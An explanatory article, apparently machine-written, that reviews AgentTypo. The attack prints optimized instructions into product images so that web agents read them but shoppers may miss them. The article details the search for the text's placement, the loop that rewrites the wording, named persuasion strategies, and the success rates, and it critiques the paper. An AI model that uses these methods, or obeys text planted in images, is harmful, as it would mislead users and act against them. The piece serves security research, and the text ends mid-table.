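# AgentTypo: optimized text in images as a prompt injection attack on web agents

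## Text inside images and the agents that read it

AgentTypo (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is an attack on web agents, programs in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and answers on a user's behalf. The attack writes instructions into the images on a page and uses a search procedure to choose the text's position, size and colour so that the model will read it but a person may overlook it.

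### From false labels to instructions

The weakness behind the attack is older than web agents. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that places images and text in one numerical space, so that a program can measure how similar a picture is to a phrase. To classify a photo, the program compares it with several candidate labels and picks the nearest. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a written word could override the pictured object in CLIP's classification. In an example shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note in front of it as an iPod.

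OpenAI's own account, *Multimodal neurons*, traces the error to units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and dollar signs were enough to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

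Large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, often contain a CLIP-type image encoder, so researchers expected them to share the fault. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, measured it on two LVLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They printed a wrong answer into each picture and asked a multiple-choice question about an object, a colour, a count or common sense. They also varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the print, and found that words that were easier to see distracted the model more, which is a problem for attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

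CLIP's errors were partly due to how the question was posed. It failed when it had to choose between "dog" and "cat", but mostly succeeded when the options included a cat with the word "dog" written on it, so the encoder had evidently captured both the animal and the text. Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to LVLMs by prompting them for more information about the picture, which cut the average performance loss from 42.07% to 13.90%.

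A larger measurement followed in 2025. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photos of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a second version of every photo with the note blank and a third with the same word in a computer font. Across 99 CLIP-type models the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The LVLMs differed widely:

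| Model | Accuracy, blank note | Accuracy, misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model behind the encoder makes an LVLM harder to mislead. The one exception was the Gemma 3 family, which did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion. The computer font had much the same effect as handwriting.

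By these figures, a false label hardly affects GPT-4o, one of the models that AgentTypo later attacked successfully. But an instruction in an image tries to change the model's task, rather than just mislead it about the picture. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) names two works that moved from false labels to instructions. FigStep rendered harmful requests as pictures of text to get them past safety training that dealt mainly with typed words. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites its success rate as 82.5% across six open-source LVLMs. Kimura and colleagues (2024) put an alternative task into the image for the model to carry out instead of the user's. A third work, SceneTAP, still aimed to cause misleading answers, but planned the wording and placement of the text together so that it would fit the scene.

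Larger models may be more vulnerable to instructions in images, even though *SCAM* found the larger LLaVA more resistant to labels. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), the LLaVA models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters never gave the reply the attacker wanted, whatever the size, opacity or position of the text, while the 72-billion-parameter model gave it up to 68.8% of the time. Perhaps the attack works only if a model is good enough to read a sentence in a picture and treat it as a request. The evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from one model family and one target reply.

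Drawing an instruction as an image does not always help the attacker, either. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to extract forbidden answers, both as typed text and as black print on a white picture. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed prompts and at most 8% of the pictured ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% and 22%. Mistral-Large-3 and a small Qwen model complied at fairly similar rates either way. Print 6 pixels high seldom worked on any model except the Qwen, and success levelled off at 10 to 12 pixels. However, these prompts requested harmful content, which models are trained to refuse. An attacker on a shopping site usually wants something ordinary, such as one more item in the cart, so that training may not apply.

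### How planted words reach a web agent

Security researchers call this second kind of attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user never sees or approves them. Li and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the first example. The attack works because the user's request and the page's contents arrive in the same input, and the model can't reliably tell which words came from the user. Most early versions put the text in the page's HTML source code, which fails if the agent receives only a picture of the page.

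The agent that AgentTypo attacks follows the design of VisualWebArena, a set of test websites with tasks that require looking at pictures. Li and colleagues write one step of it as

[rₜ, aₜ] = f(P, oₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

where P is the user's instruction, oₜ₋₁ is what the agent has just received from the page, and Rₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁ are its earlier reasoning and actions. The function f is the LVLM. It returns a new piece of reasoning, rₜ, and a new action, aₜ.

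Suppose a user asks for the email address of someone selling a phone on a classifieds site. A script draws a numbered box around every element on the page that a visitor could click or type into. The program then takes a screenshot of the page with these boxes and compiles a text list of the same elements, a pairing called Set-of-Mark (SoM). In the next step, called self-captioning, the LVLM describes each image on the page separately, and the program adds the descriptions to the text. The LVLM then receives the screenshot, list, captions, user's request and record so far together, and chooses an action, such as clicking element 12. The browser carries out the action, and the cycle repeats with the updated page until the agent gives its answer.

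The seller's photo of the phone reaches the model twice. It appears as a small part of the screenshot, where any words on it may be hard to read. The model also captions the photo separately, at a larger size, and any words it copies into the caption become ordinary text in the list, next to the price and title. Someone who can change only a picture can therefore get sentences into the agent's text input.

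### VWA-Adv and AgentAttack

AgentTypo uses VWA-Adv, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. It has 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena's three sites (classified ads, shopping and a Reddit-like forum). The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change their own picture or text, but not other people's listings, the site's design, the agent or the user's request.

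Wu and colleagues built each task from an existing VisualWebArena task that the best available agent had completed. They chose an image or text that the agent had encountered along the way and wrote an attacker's goal for it. Some goals are to plant false information about an item's colour, price, number of reviews or seller's email address. Others are to cause a wrong action, such as adding an item to the cart, leaving a comment or passing over a product. A script checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each run starts on the page where the doctored item appears, so the ASR does not account for whether an agent would reach that page, and it is not an estimate of how often an agent would come to harm on the open web.

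Wu and colleagues' own attack on closed models, which Li and colleagues call AgentAttack, adds faint noise to the picture instead of words. No pixel value may change by more than 16 steps on a scale of 256, a common limit for changes that people do not notice. Since the attacker cannot compute gradients through a closed model such as GPT-4o, the method tunes the noise δ on four CLIP models, in the hope that other models will react alike. It looks for the δ that maximises

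Σᵢ [ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻)) ]

Here x is the original picture, Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures similarity. The phrase z describes what the attacker wants the model to find ("a white cellphone"), and z⁻ describes what is there ("a black cellphone"). The full method, which uses z⁻ and four CLIP models, led GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to write the target caption for 71% of the doctored images. Without z⁻ the figure fell to 46%, and with any single CLIP model it fell to between 9% and 31%.

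The effect was weaker on complete agents. GPT-4o agents with self-captioning reached the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks, and those without captions did so in 10%. With self-captioning, 38% of the captions were false in the way the attacker intended, so at least half of the false captions did not lead the agent to the attacker's goal. The lower rate without captions is consistent with the two routes described above, since the doctored picture fills less than 5% of the screenshot. Wu and colleagues found in a separate simulation that the noise worked better when the picture took up more of the screen and when no other text described the item.

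Noise of this kind can make a model see a different colour far more easily than it can make it read a particular email address. CLIP condenses a whole picture or phrase into one list of numbers. "A white cellphone" and "a black cellphone" describe a visible difference, so the search can adjust the picture to match one phrase rather than the other. Two email addresses that differ by a few letters describe no such difference, so the similarity score gives the search little guidance. The noise must also work on a model whose encoder the attacker does not know, and an exact string of characters probably will not survive that transfer, though a broad impression may. When Li and colleagues ran AgentAttack, it succeeded in 14% of the colour tasks and none of the email tasks. AgentTypo, which prints the address in the image, succeeded in 65% of the email tasks.

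Li and colleagues attribute the failure to noise itself, which they say cannot encode precise text, but another attack by Wu and colleagues shows that it can. The agents in that attack got their captions from a separate model with public weights, so Wu and colleagues could tune the noise directly on the captioner. The noise made it write whole sentences, including a false seller's name, and 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text. GPT-4o agents then followed the attacker in 31% of tasks. The obstacle is the use of CLIP as a stand-in for a closed model. Li and colleagues also call the noise brittle when a program resizes the picture, whereas Wu and colleagues tested several display resolutions and found no change in its success.

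### The claim to be first

Li and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, AgentTypo is the first framework to expose typographic weaknesses in LVLM agents. In at least two earlier works, agents had already followed readable instructions shown on a screen. *AgentTypo*'s review of earlier attacks doesn't mention either one.

In November 2024 Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, placed conspicuous pop-ups in front of agents, some of them on VisualWebArena. Each pop-up carried a short version of the user's request and an instruction to click. GPT-4o agents clicked in 62.1% of the steps in which a pop-up appeared. Blank pop-ups drew no clicks, so the effect depended on the words. The agent also received some of those words in a separate text description. When that description was empty and the agent could get the words only from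 the image, the rate fell to 42.9%, which is still large. The attack depended much more on knowing what the user had asked for, since the rate was only 8.0% with a guess at the request and 1.1% with a generic virus warning.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues) went further in June 2025, four months before AgentTypo. Its 306 test cases put visible instructions into pop-ups, chat messages and emails on imitations of five well-known services. Many of the instructions called for serious harm, such as sending private files to a stranger. Agents confined to a browser carried out the attacker's task in up to 100% of cases on some sites, and computer-use agents, which control a whole computer, did so in up to 51%. The browser result is weak evidence about images, because the instructions were also in the HTML, which browser agents can read. The computer-use result is better evidence that an agent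 will obey text it sees in an image, because those agents worked from screenshots.

The claim to be first is therefore wrong if read broadly, but a narrower version holds. Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues controlled a whole pop-up or message and made no attempt to hide it. AgentTypo confines the text to a picture that a seller could upload anyway, and automatically searches for an appearance that balances how easily the agent can read the text against how noticeable it is. It also uses language models to reword the text based on how the agent responds. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) had already tested simply embedding instructions in an image, but this failed to hijack the agents, which ran on the smaller open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision.

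## How AgentTypo chooses the look and the wording of its text

AgentTypo has two parts. Automatic typographic prompt injection (ATPI) takes a fixed sentence and, without running the target agent, searches for a way to print it on a picture. AgentTypo-pro also rewrites the sentence, trying each new wording on an agent and using the outcome to write the next one.

### What the attacker can change and observe

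Li and colleagues assume the same attacker as VWA-Adv, a seller who can edit only their own pictures and descriptions. The attack is black-box, so the attacker has no access to the agent's design or to the model's weights, gradients or output probabilities. Li and colleagues also mention a case with no malicious seller, where a site's developer downloads an image that already contains the attack text.

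Li and colleagues test attackers with two levels of access. The image-only attacker changes just the picture, while a "high-permission" attacker also inserts text into the Set-of-Mark list or the accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page. When they compared different agent designs, they also replaced the picture's caption with the attacker's text. A seller's description may well appear in the agent's text input, but a seller can't overwrite a caption, because the agent's software produces it. The image-only attacker is therefore closer to the seller that the attack is supposed to model.

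AgentTypo-pro also needs the action that the agent took and the state of the page afterwards. A seller can't watch a stranger's agent, so they would have to run a similar agent on a copy of the page, as Li and colleagues did in a simulated environment. The copy would have to be accurate, because the published prompts for causing wrong actions give the number of the element to click, and the agent's script assigns those numbers when it processes the page. If the real page had one more button than the copy, the number might point to the wrong element.

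### How ATPI scores a candidate

ATPI starts with a picture and a sentence to print on it, the prompt P. Each trial has five steps:

1. The program picks a position, size, colour and so on, and prints P on the picture accordingly.
2. Several vision-language models, which stand in for the unknown model behind the agent, each write a short caption covering the picture's content and any text in it.
3. A text-embedding model converts P and each caption into lists of numbers, and the program calculates how similar they are.
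4. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, compares the altered picture with the original.
5. The program combines the two results into one number, the loss, and stores it with the settings that produced it.

The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ cos(E(P), E(Cᵢ)) + λ · LPIPS(I, I′)

Here n is the number of stand-in models, Cᵢ is the caption from the i-th model, E is the embedding model, and I and I′ are the original and altered pictures. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the captions get closer to P. The weight λ, which Li and colleagues set to 10, determines how much a visible change counts against a candidate.

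ATPI compares a stand-in model's caption of the picture with a phrase, whereas AgentAttack compares the picture itself with a phrase. ATPI's similarity therefore rises much only if the stand-in reads the text. This captioning resembles the agent's self-captioning step, but the stand-ins receive only the picture, so the loss does not measure whether an agent could read the words in the smaller copy on the screenshot. Averaging over several models favours text that most of them can read, which should help the attack work on other models. Li and colleagues don't name the stand-ins in their description, so it is unclear whether any of them also powered the agents under attack.

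The similarity score is less reliable when exact characters matter. A caption that gets one letter of an email address wrong probably scores almost as well as one that copies it perfectly, though the mistake would ruin the attack. Even a caption that copies the text perfectly will usually score below 1, because it also describes the rest of the picture.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found some support for using similarity as a guide. They rendered jailbreak prompts as images in twelve font sizes and measured the distance between each image's embedding and that of its text. Models complied more often when the distance was shorter, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. But the correlation seems to depend on the font sizes that were too small to read. Between 10 and 28 pixels, one of their two distance measures fell from 1.19 to 1.09, while GPT-4o's compliance went from 6.4% to 5.7% and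 Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 21.6% to 18.0%. Greater similarity may therefore help the attacker very little once a model can read the text.

### Measuring how visible the text is

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, developed LPIPS because pixel-by-pixel comparisons of pictures often disagree with human judgment. Blurring a photo, for example, changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. To calculate LPIPS, a program passes both pictures through a neural network that can classify images, compares the network's internal activations, and averages the weighted differences over the picture. To set the weights, the researchers used judgments from people who looked at a small patch of a photo and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original.

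The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and compression, but not overlaid text. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of a picture from influencing the answers. But meaning surely affects how noticeable a planted instruction is. A visitor will probably pay more attention to a readable sentence on a photo of a phone than to a smudge with the same LPIPS. Averaging over the whole picture is also a problem, because small, sharp print in the corner of a large photo adds little to the score even if a visitor can read it easily.

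A more direct test is to ask people what they see, as *When Agents See Differently* (2026) did for low-contrast text at the top of a phone app's screen. Of 186 people who looked at screenshots, 88.7% reported nothing unusual, the others mentioned things like a missing back button, and none noticed the text. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still could not see it. Another nine people used the app on their own phones, and none noticed it either. Li and colleagues report no such test of AgentTypo's pictures, and they acknowledge that high success rates currently require fairly conspicuous text. A low LPIPS score is therefore weak evidence that a shopper would miss the words.

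### What the weight does

At λ = 10, an increase of 0.01 in LPIPS cancels a gain of 0.1 in similarity. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, candidate A is easier for the models to read and candidate B changes the picture less.

| Candidate | Similarity | LPIPS | Loss at λ = 10 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.58 |

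ATPI picks the candidate with the lower loss, so it would choose B at λ = 10 and A at λ = 1. The two candidates tie when λ is about 6.7, which is the difference in similarity (0.20) divided by the difference in LPIPS (0.03). Li and colleagues chose λ = 10 after trying values from 0.1 to 100.

AgentAttack, in contrast, keeps the change to each pixel within a fixed limit that Wu and colleagues set, even when a larger change would make the attack more effective. ATPI has no such limit, so a letter can turn a white pixel black if the loss is still lower.

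The formula does imply a looser limit on the whole picture. The range of transparency values presumably includes completely invisible text, which has an LPIPS of 0. Its similarity, s₀, is whatever the caption of the untouched picture happens to have in common with P. Visible text with similarity s has a lower loss than invisible text only if

LPIPS < (s − s₀)/λ

Since s cannot exceed 1, LPIPS at λ = 10 can be at most 0.1 if s₀ is 0, or 0.07 if s₀ is 0.3. If no readable version of the text stays under the limit, the invisible text has the lowest loss, even though it is useless to the attacker.

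### Searching for a position, size and colour

ATPI varies the text's position, font size, colour, number of lines, contrast and transparency. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* measured how size, opacity and position affected an attack on the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The attack succeeded 2.0% of the time with 8-point text and 68.8% with 20-point text. Reducing the opacity to a quarter lowered success from 68.8% to 24.7%, and success ranged from 35.0% to 68.8% across four text positions.

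Other models are less sensitive to faint text. When Balakrishnan and colleagues halved the contrast of black text on a white background, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance fell from 18.0% to 14.9%, and the other three models' compliance changed by less than two percentage points. The effect may be different for text over a busy photo.

With the ranges that Li and colleagues allow, a picture of 500 by 500 pixels has more than 10¹⁹ possible combinations of the six properties. Each trial needs a caption from every stand-in model, so ATPI can test only a tiny fraction of them. It also can't calculate which small change would lower the loss, because it has no gradients. It therefore uses the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a general method for tuning settings when each test is expensive. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes how it works:

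1. Run a few trials with random settings.
2. Sort all trials so far by loss. Call the best fraction, γ, good and the rest bad.
3. Estimate how densely the good trials cluster around each possible setting x, which gives a function l(x). Do the same for the bad trials, which gives g(x).
4. Draw some new candidates from l(x) and pick the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
5. Run a trial with it, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.

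The densities are essentially smoothed histograms. If most of the good trials put the text near the bottom of the picture and the bad trials are spread evenly, l/g will be high near the bottom, so the next trial will probably put the text there too.

The reason for using the ratio follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability that a setting x belongs to the good group is

P(good | x) = γ l(x) / [γ l(x) + (1 − γ) g(x)]

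which rises whenever l(x)/g(x) rises. Suppose that γ is 0.1. A setting that is equally common in both groups has a 10% chance of being good, and one that is nine times as dense among the good trials has a 50% chance.

This rule accounts for how likely a setting is to be good, but not how good it might be. As a result, Watanabe notes, TPE tends to search close to settings that have already worked. ATPI may therefore settle on an acceptable position and miss a better one elsewhere in the picture.

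Li and colleagues ran TPE with Optuna, an open-source tuning library, but they do not report their settings. By default, Optuna begins with 10 random trials, counts the best tenth of trials (up to 25) as good, and compares 24 candidates at each step. It also models each property separately, which could make the search less effective here because the best colour depends on the position. Pale grey text, for example, might be readable but discreet on a grey wall and unreadable on a white one. Ishikawa (2020) explains in *“Multivariate” TPE Makes Optuna Even More Powerful* that separate modelling ignores such dependencies, and that joint modelling found better solutions in tests on tuning neural networks. If Li and colleagues kept the defaults, a better search might find text that is less visible or easier for models to read than theirs.

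### From text that is read to text that is obeyed

ATPI's loss doesn't depend on what an agent does, so a sentence that every stand-in model copies into its caption scores well even if no agent would act on it.

Making text easier to read can increase refusals. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) adjusted pictures of harmful requests in very small print to bring each picture's embedding closer to that of its text. In 50 tests on GPT-4o, failures to read the print fell from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attempt succeeded. A request to put an item in a cart is less likely to cause a refusal, but an agent can still ignore it.

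AgentTypo-base, which is ATPI on its own, uses the same wording as AgentAttack. AgentTypo-pro adds a system with four parts to improve the wording:

- **Attacker:** a language model that writes the prompt. Its input contains the attacker's goal, the earlier prompts with the agent's responses and scores, several successful prompts from other tasks, and a strategy from a library.
- **Scorer:** a language model that compares the goal with the agent's action and the updated page, and gives a score from 0 to 1.
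- **Summarizer:** a language model that compares a successful prompt with the failed one before it and writes down what seems to have made the difference.
- **Retrieval:** a search through the log of past successes for the five examples closest to the current goal and prompt, again by cosine similarity of embeddings.

At each step, the attacker model writes a prompt and ATPI prints it on the picture. The agent then runs, and the scorer sends its score back to the attacker model. The process stops when the score passes 0.8 or after 20 steps. Li and colleagues chose 0.8 because failed attempts consistently scored below 0.5.

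This arrangement needs far fewer tests on the agent than captions from the stand-in models. For example, if ATPI used an invented 100 trials and three stand-in models for every prompt, 20 steps would require 6,000 captions but only 20 prompts would be tried on the agent. If the attacker worked on a private copy of the site, the real site would not detect these tests by watching for repeated visits from a suspicious agent.

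After a successful attack, the summarizer's finding goes into the strategy library as a name, a definition and an example, unless the library already contains something similar. Later attacks can draw on it because the program adds text from the library to the attacker model's input. Li and colleagues call this continual learning, although the language models themselves do not change.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already combined extracting strategies with retrieving them to make chatbots produce forbidden answers. Li and colleagues cite it, but write that they are the first to combine the two to strengthen an attack. Like AgentTypo, AutoDAN-Turbo had an attacker, a scorer and a summarizer, stored each strategy with a name, definition and example, and stopped at a target score or a step limit. It also found its strategies without human help, which Li and colleagues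 present as a difference between AgentTypo and earlier strategy-based jailbreaks.

AgentTypo-pro is essentially an adaptation of AutoDAN-Turbo to web agents, with ATPI added to put the words into an image. AutoDAN-Turbo looks for past situations in which the target gave a similar response, then picks the strategies that raised the score most. AgentTypo-pro searches by goal and prompt instead, and its scorer judges actions on a web page as well as text.

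Li and colleagues publish four of the strategies the summarizer found. The first two in the table are for causing wrong actions, and the others are for planting false information.

| Strategy | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Contextual reinforcement | Adds specific details about the item to tie the instruction to it |
| Direct command reinforcement | Uses more forceful language to make the action seem necessary |
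| Normal information camouflage | Imitates the ordinary wording of a web page |
| Negation of correct information | Dismisses the true detail and gives a false one in its place |

These descriptions are easy to understand, unlike the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. They are less reliable as explanations of why an attack worked. The summarizer compares two prompts along with the agent's actions and the scores, but it receives no information about the layout, which ATPI chooses anew for each prompt. If an attack succeeded because its text was larger or better placed, the summarizer would still attribute the success to the wording. Two prompts can also differ in several ways at once, and an agent may respond differently to the same prompt on another run. To find out whether forceful language itself matters, Li and colleagues would have to change only that language, keep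 the layout fixed and repeat the test many times.

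## What the tests measured and how far the results reach

Li and colleagues tested AgentTypo on five models released in 2023 or 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The tasks came from VWA-Adv, which has 200 tasks according to Wu and colleagues, who built it. Li and colleagues put the number at 77 and don't explain the difference.

### What counted as a success

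A prompt had to work in three separate runs of the agent. The language model that scores AgentTypo-pro's attempts also scored the test results, and any score above 0.8 counted as a success. Li and colleagues used this model instead of VWA-Adv's own scripts. They reviewed its scores by hand and with fixed rules, but don't report how often they were wrong.

Requiring three successes makes it harder for a prompt to pass by luck, but AgentTypo-pro can try up to 20 prompts on each task. If every prompt worked half the time, any one of them would have a 1 in 8 chance of working three times in a row, but the chance that at least one of the 20 did so would be 93%. Some of the reported successes may therefore be prompts that would often fail if they were run again. Rerunning the winning prompts would have shown how often they fail, but Li and colleagues report no such test. More tries did raise the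 success rate on GPT-4o, from about 32% with a limit of 5 steps to 69% with a limit of 25.

The published rates also don't fit 77 tasks with one verdict each. A rate that rounds to 0.02 requires at least 41 verdicts, and one that rounds to 0.03 requires at least 29. With GPT-4o, one of the weaker attacks scored 0.03 on the classifieds site. With Gemini, it scored 0.03 on the shopping site and 0.02 on the forum. The three sites together would require at least 99 verdicts. Perhaps Li and colleagues counted some runs or attempts separately, which would make the three-run rule less strict than it sounds.

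### Success rates

Li and colleagues compared AgentTypo-pro with four other attacks. Raw injection puts VWA-Adv's original prompts into the agent's text input. InjecAgent uses GPT-4 to write the prompts, and AdvAgent trains a smaller language model on prompts that worked. AgentAttack adds noise to the image and, in the image+text setting, also puts its prompt into the text.

| Setting | Attack | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
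|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only | AgentAttack | 22% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| Image-only | AgentTypo-pro | 44% | 45% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| Image+text | Raw injection | 7% | 5% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Image+text | AgentAttack | 24% | 26% | 26% | 15% | 17% |
| Image+text | InjecAgent | 41% | 35% | 41% | 26% | 29% |
| Image+text | AdvAgent | 62% | 60% | 63% | 45% | 46% |
| Image+text | AgentTypo-pro | 75% | 68% | 73% | 54% | 52% |

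In image-only attacks on GPT-4o, AgentTypo-pro succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 23% for AgentAttack. On 77 tasks, that is about 35 successes against 18, a gap too large to explain by chance. AgentAttack's 23% is close to the 19% that Wu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o agents with self-captioning, so Li and colleagues do not seem to have run a weakened version of the attack.

In the image+text setting, AgentTypo-pro's lead over AdvAgent is probably real but modest. On GPT-4o, AgentTypo-pro reached 68%, compared with 26% for AgentAttack and 60% for AdvAgent, which doesn't alter the image. The 8-point lead over AdvAgent amounts to about six of the 77 tasks, and with that many tasks a single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. But AgentTypo-pro beat AdvAgent on all five models, by 6 to 13 points.

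AgentTypo's advantage over noise is clearest when the attacker wants to plant a specific piece of false information. It succeeded in 65% of the tasks with a wrong email address, compared with none for AgentAttack, in 75% of those with a wrong location, compared with 12%, and in 42% of those with a wrong colour, compared with 14%. Colour may be the hardest because the photo contradicts the printed claim, whereas a photo of a phone, for example, doesn't show the correct email address. Li and colleagues don't report the number of tasks in each category or a separate success rate for wrong actions, which they consider harder to cause than false answers.

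### What the image adds

Li and colleagues removed some parts of the attack and repeated the tests to see which parts mattered. The table combines those results with the full system's image-only scores.

| Version | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATPI with fixed wording | 45% | 41% | 43% | 38% | 32% |
| Optimized wording, image only | 44% | 45% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
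| Optimized wording, text only | 62% | 63% | 64% | 47% | 44% |
| Optimized wording, image and text | 75% | 68% | 73% | 54% | 52% |

On GPT-4o, the optimized wording succeeded 63% of the time through the text input alone, and adding the image raised this only to 68%. The gain was 13 points on GPT-4V and between 7 and 9 on the other three models. The two channels must have succeeded on many of the same tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as strongly complementary. If success through the image had been independent of success through the text, the combined rate on GPT-4o would have been about 80%.

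The text-only version was also not clearly better than AdvAgent, scoring between 2 points lower and 3 points higher. AgentTypo-pro's lead over AdvAgent therefore seems to come from putting the prompt in the image as well as the text, rather than from writing better prompts. AdvAgent's prompts might have gained as much if ATPI had also printed them on the image, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

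ATPI printed the original VWA-Adv prompts without rewriting them and averaged 40% success across the five models. The full system averaged the same 40% when it could use only the image. If both results are image-only, then the attacker model, strategy library and retrieval of past successes added nothing to the image attack. In the text input, however, rewriting raised success on GPT-4o from 5% to 63%.

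One explanation is that success depended mainly on whether the agent could read the text in the image. Simple wording may have been enough for legible text, and no rewording would have helped if the agent couldn't read it. Wu and colleagues checked something similar for AgentAttack by counting how many captions contained the attacker's claim. Li and colleagues report no such count, so their results don't show whether agents in the failed attacks couldn't read the text or read it and ignored it.

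This reading assumes that the fixed-wording test was image-only. Li and colleagues imply this by describing ATPI as inserting the prompt into the image and mentioning the text input only for other versions. But they never state it, and the figures they list beside the test's result for raw injection and AgentAttack come from the image+text setting. If the fixed-wording test also used the text input, the rewriting may have helped in images after all.

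Li and colleagues also compared three agent designs, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The attack worked best on agents that received a screenshot, captions and a Set-of-Mark list, and worst on agents that received only text. The researchers suggest that developers have defended models more against typed injections than against injections in images. The comparison can't show this, because the agents with images received the attacker's words in more places (the picture, the element list and the caption). When only one channel carried the optimized wording, the attack worked better through text than through the image on every model.

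### Whether the comparisons are fair

Only AgentAttack has a fixed limit on how much it may change each pixel, so a higher success rate for AgentTypo doesn't show that it is the better attack at the same level of visibility. However, loosening the limit might not have helped AgentAttack much with exact text. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran AgentAttack with no limit on the noise against six newer models, and it never got a model to produce the target private detail or exact command.

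The other three baselines work only through text, so Li and colleagues list them all at 0% in the image-only setting. These zeros don't measure how well the prompts would work in a picture. A more useful baseline would be the same prompt printed plainly on the photo, in a sensible size and place, with no search. Without that baseline, the results show that readable text beats faint noise, but not how much ATPI's search improves on ordinary printing.

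The image+text setting also gives the attacker more access than a seller has, so the 45% success rate for image-only attacks is a better guide than the 68% for image+text to what a dishonest seller could achieve with GPT-4o. Such a seller would also have trouble using prompts that depend on element numbers.

Li and colleagues don't report how often agents reached the attacker's goal without an attack. An agent, particularly a weaker one such as GPT-4o-mini, might pass over an item or give a wrong price by mistake. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* included this control, and none of its models gave the target reply to a clean image. The omission probably matters little, because raw injection succeeded in at most 10% of tasks on any model even with the attacker's words present, and accidental successes can hardly have been more common.

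### How much faint text costs the attacker

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between success and visibility by running ATPI with λ, the weight on visible change, at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Higher values made the altered picture more like the original but lowered the success rate. They chose 10 because the gap between the success rate and the LPIPS score was largest there. That is a weak reason because the two numbers measure different things on different scales. Doubling every LPIPS score would leave the pictures unchanged but could move the largest gap to another λ. No one asked people whether they noticed the text, so the sweep also can't show which setting, if any, keeps the attack both hidden and effective.

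An experiment on photographs gives a better idea of how much hiding the text reduces an attack's success. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025) printed instructions on everyday photos and sent them to GPT-4-turbo. In neon purple, twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When they coloured each letter slightly lighter or darker than the patch of photo behind it, success fell to between 0% and 25%. Their most successful concealed version reached 64%. Shrinking the purple text also reduced success, from 37.9% at the largest size in that test to zero at a third of that size. GPT-4-turbo received no user request in these tests that could compete with the printed instruction. An agent in the middle of a task would probably be harder to divert.

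Chen and colleagues asked newer models a question about an image of a document. They had printed a competing request on the image, a single line meant to make the model issue a particular command to an outside program, such as a payment. An attack counted as successful only if the command and all its details were exactly right. They used a language model to refine the line's wording, then varied its appearance one feature at a time.

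| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: top of the image, full width, full contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| In the centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
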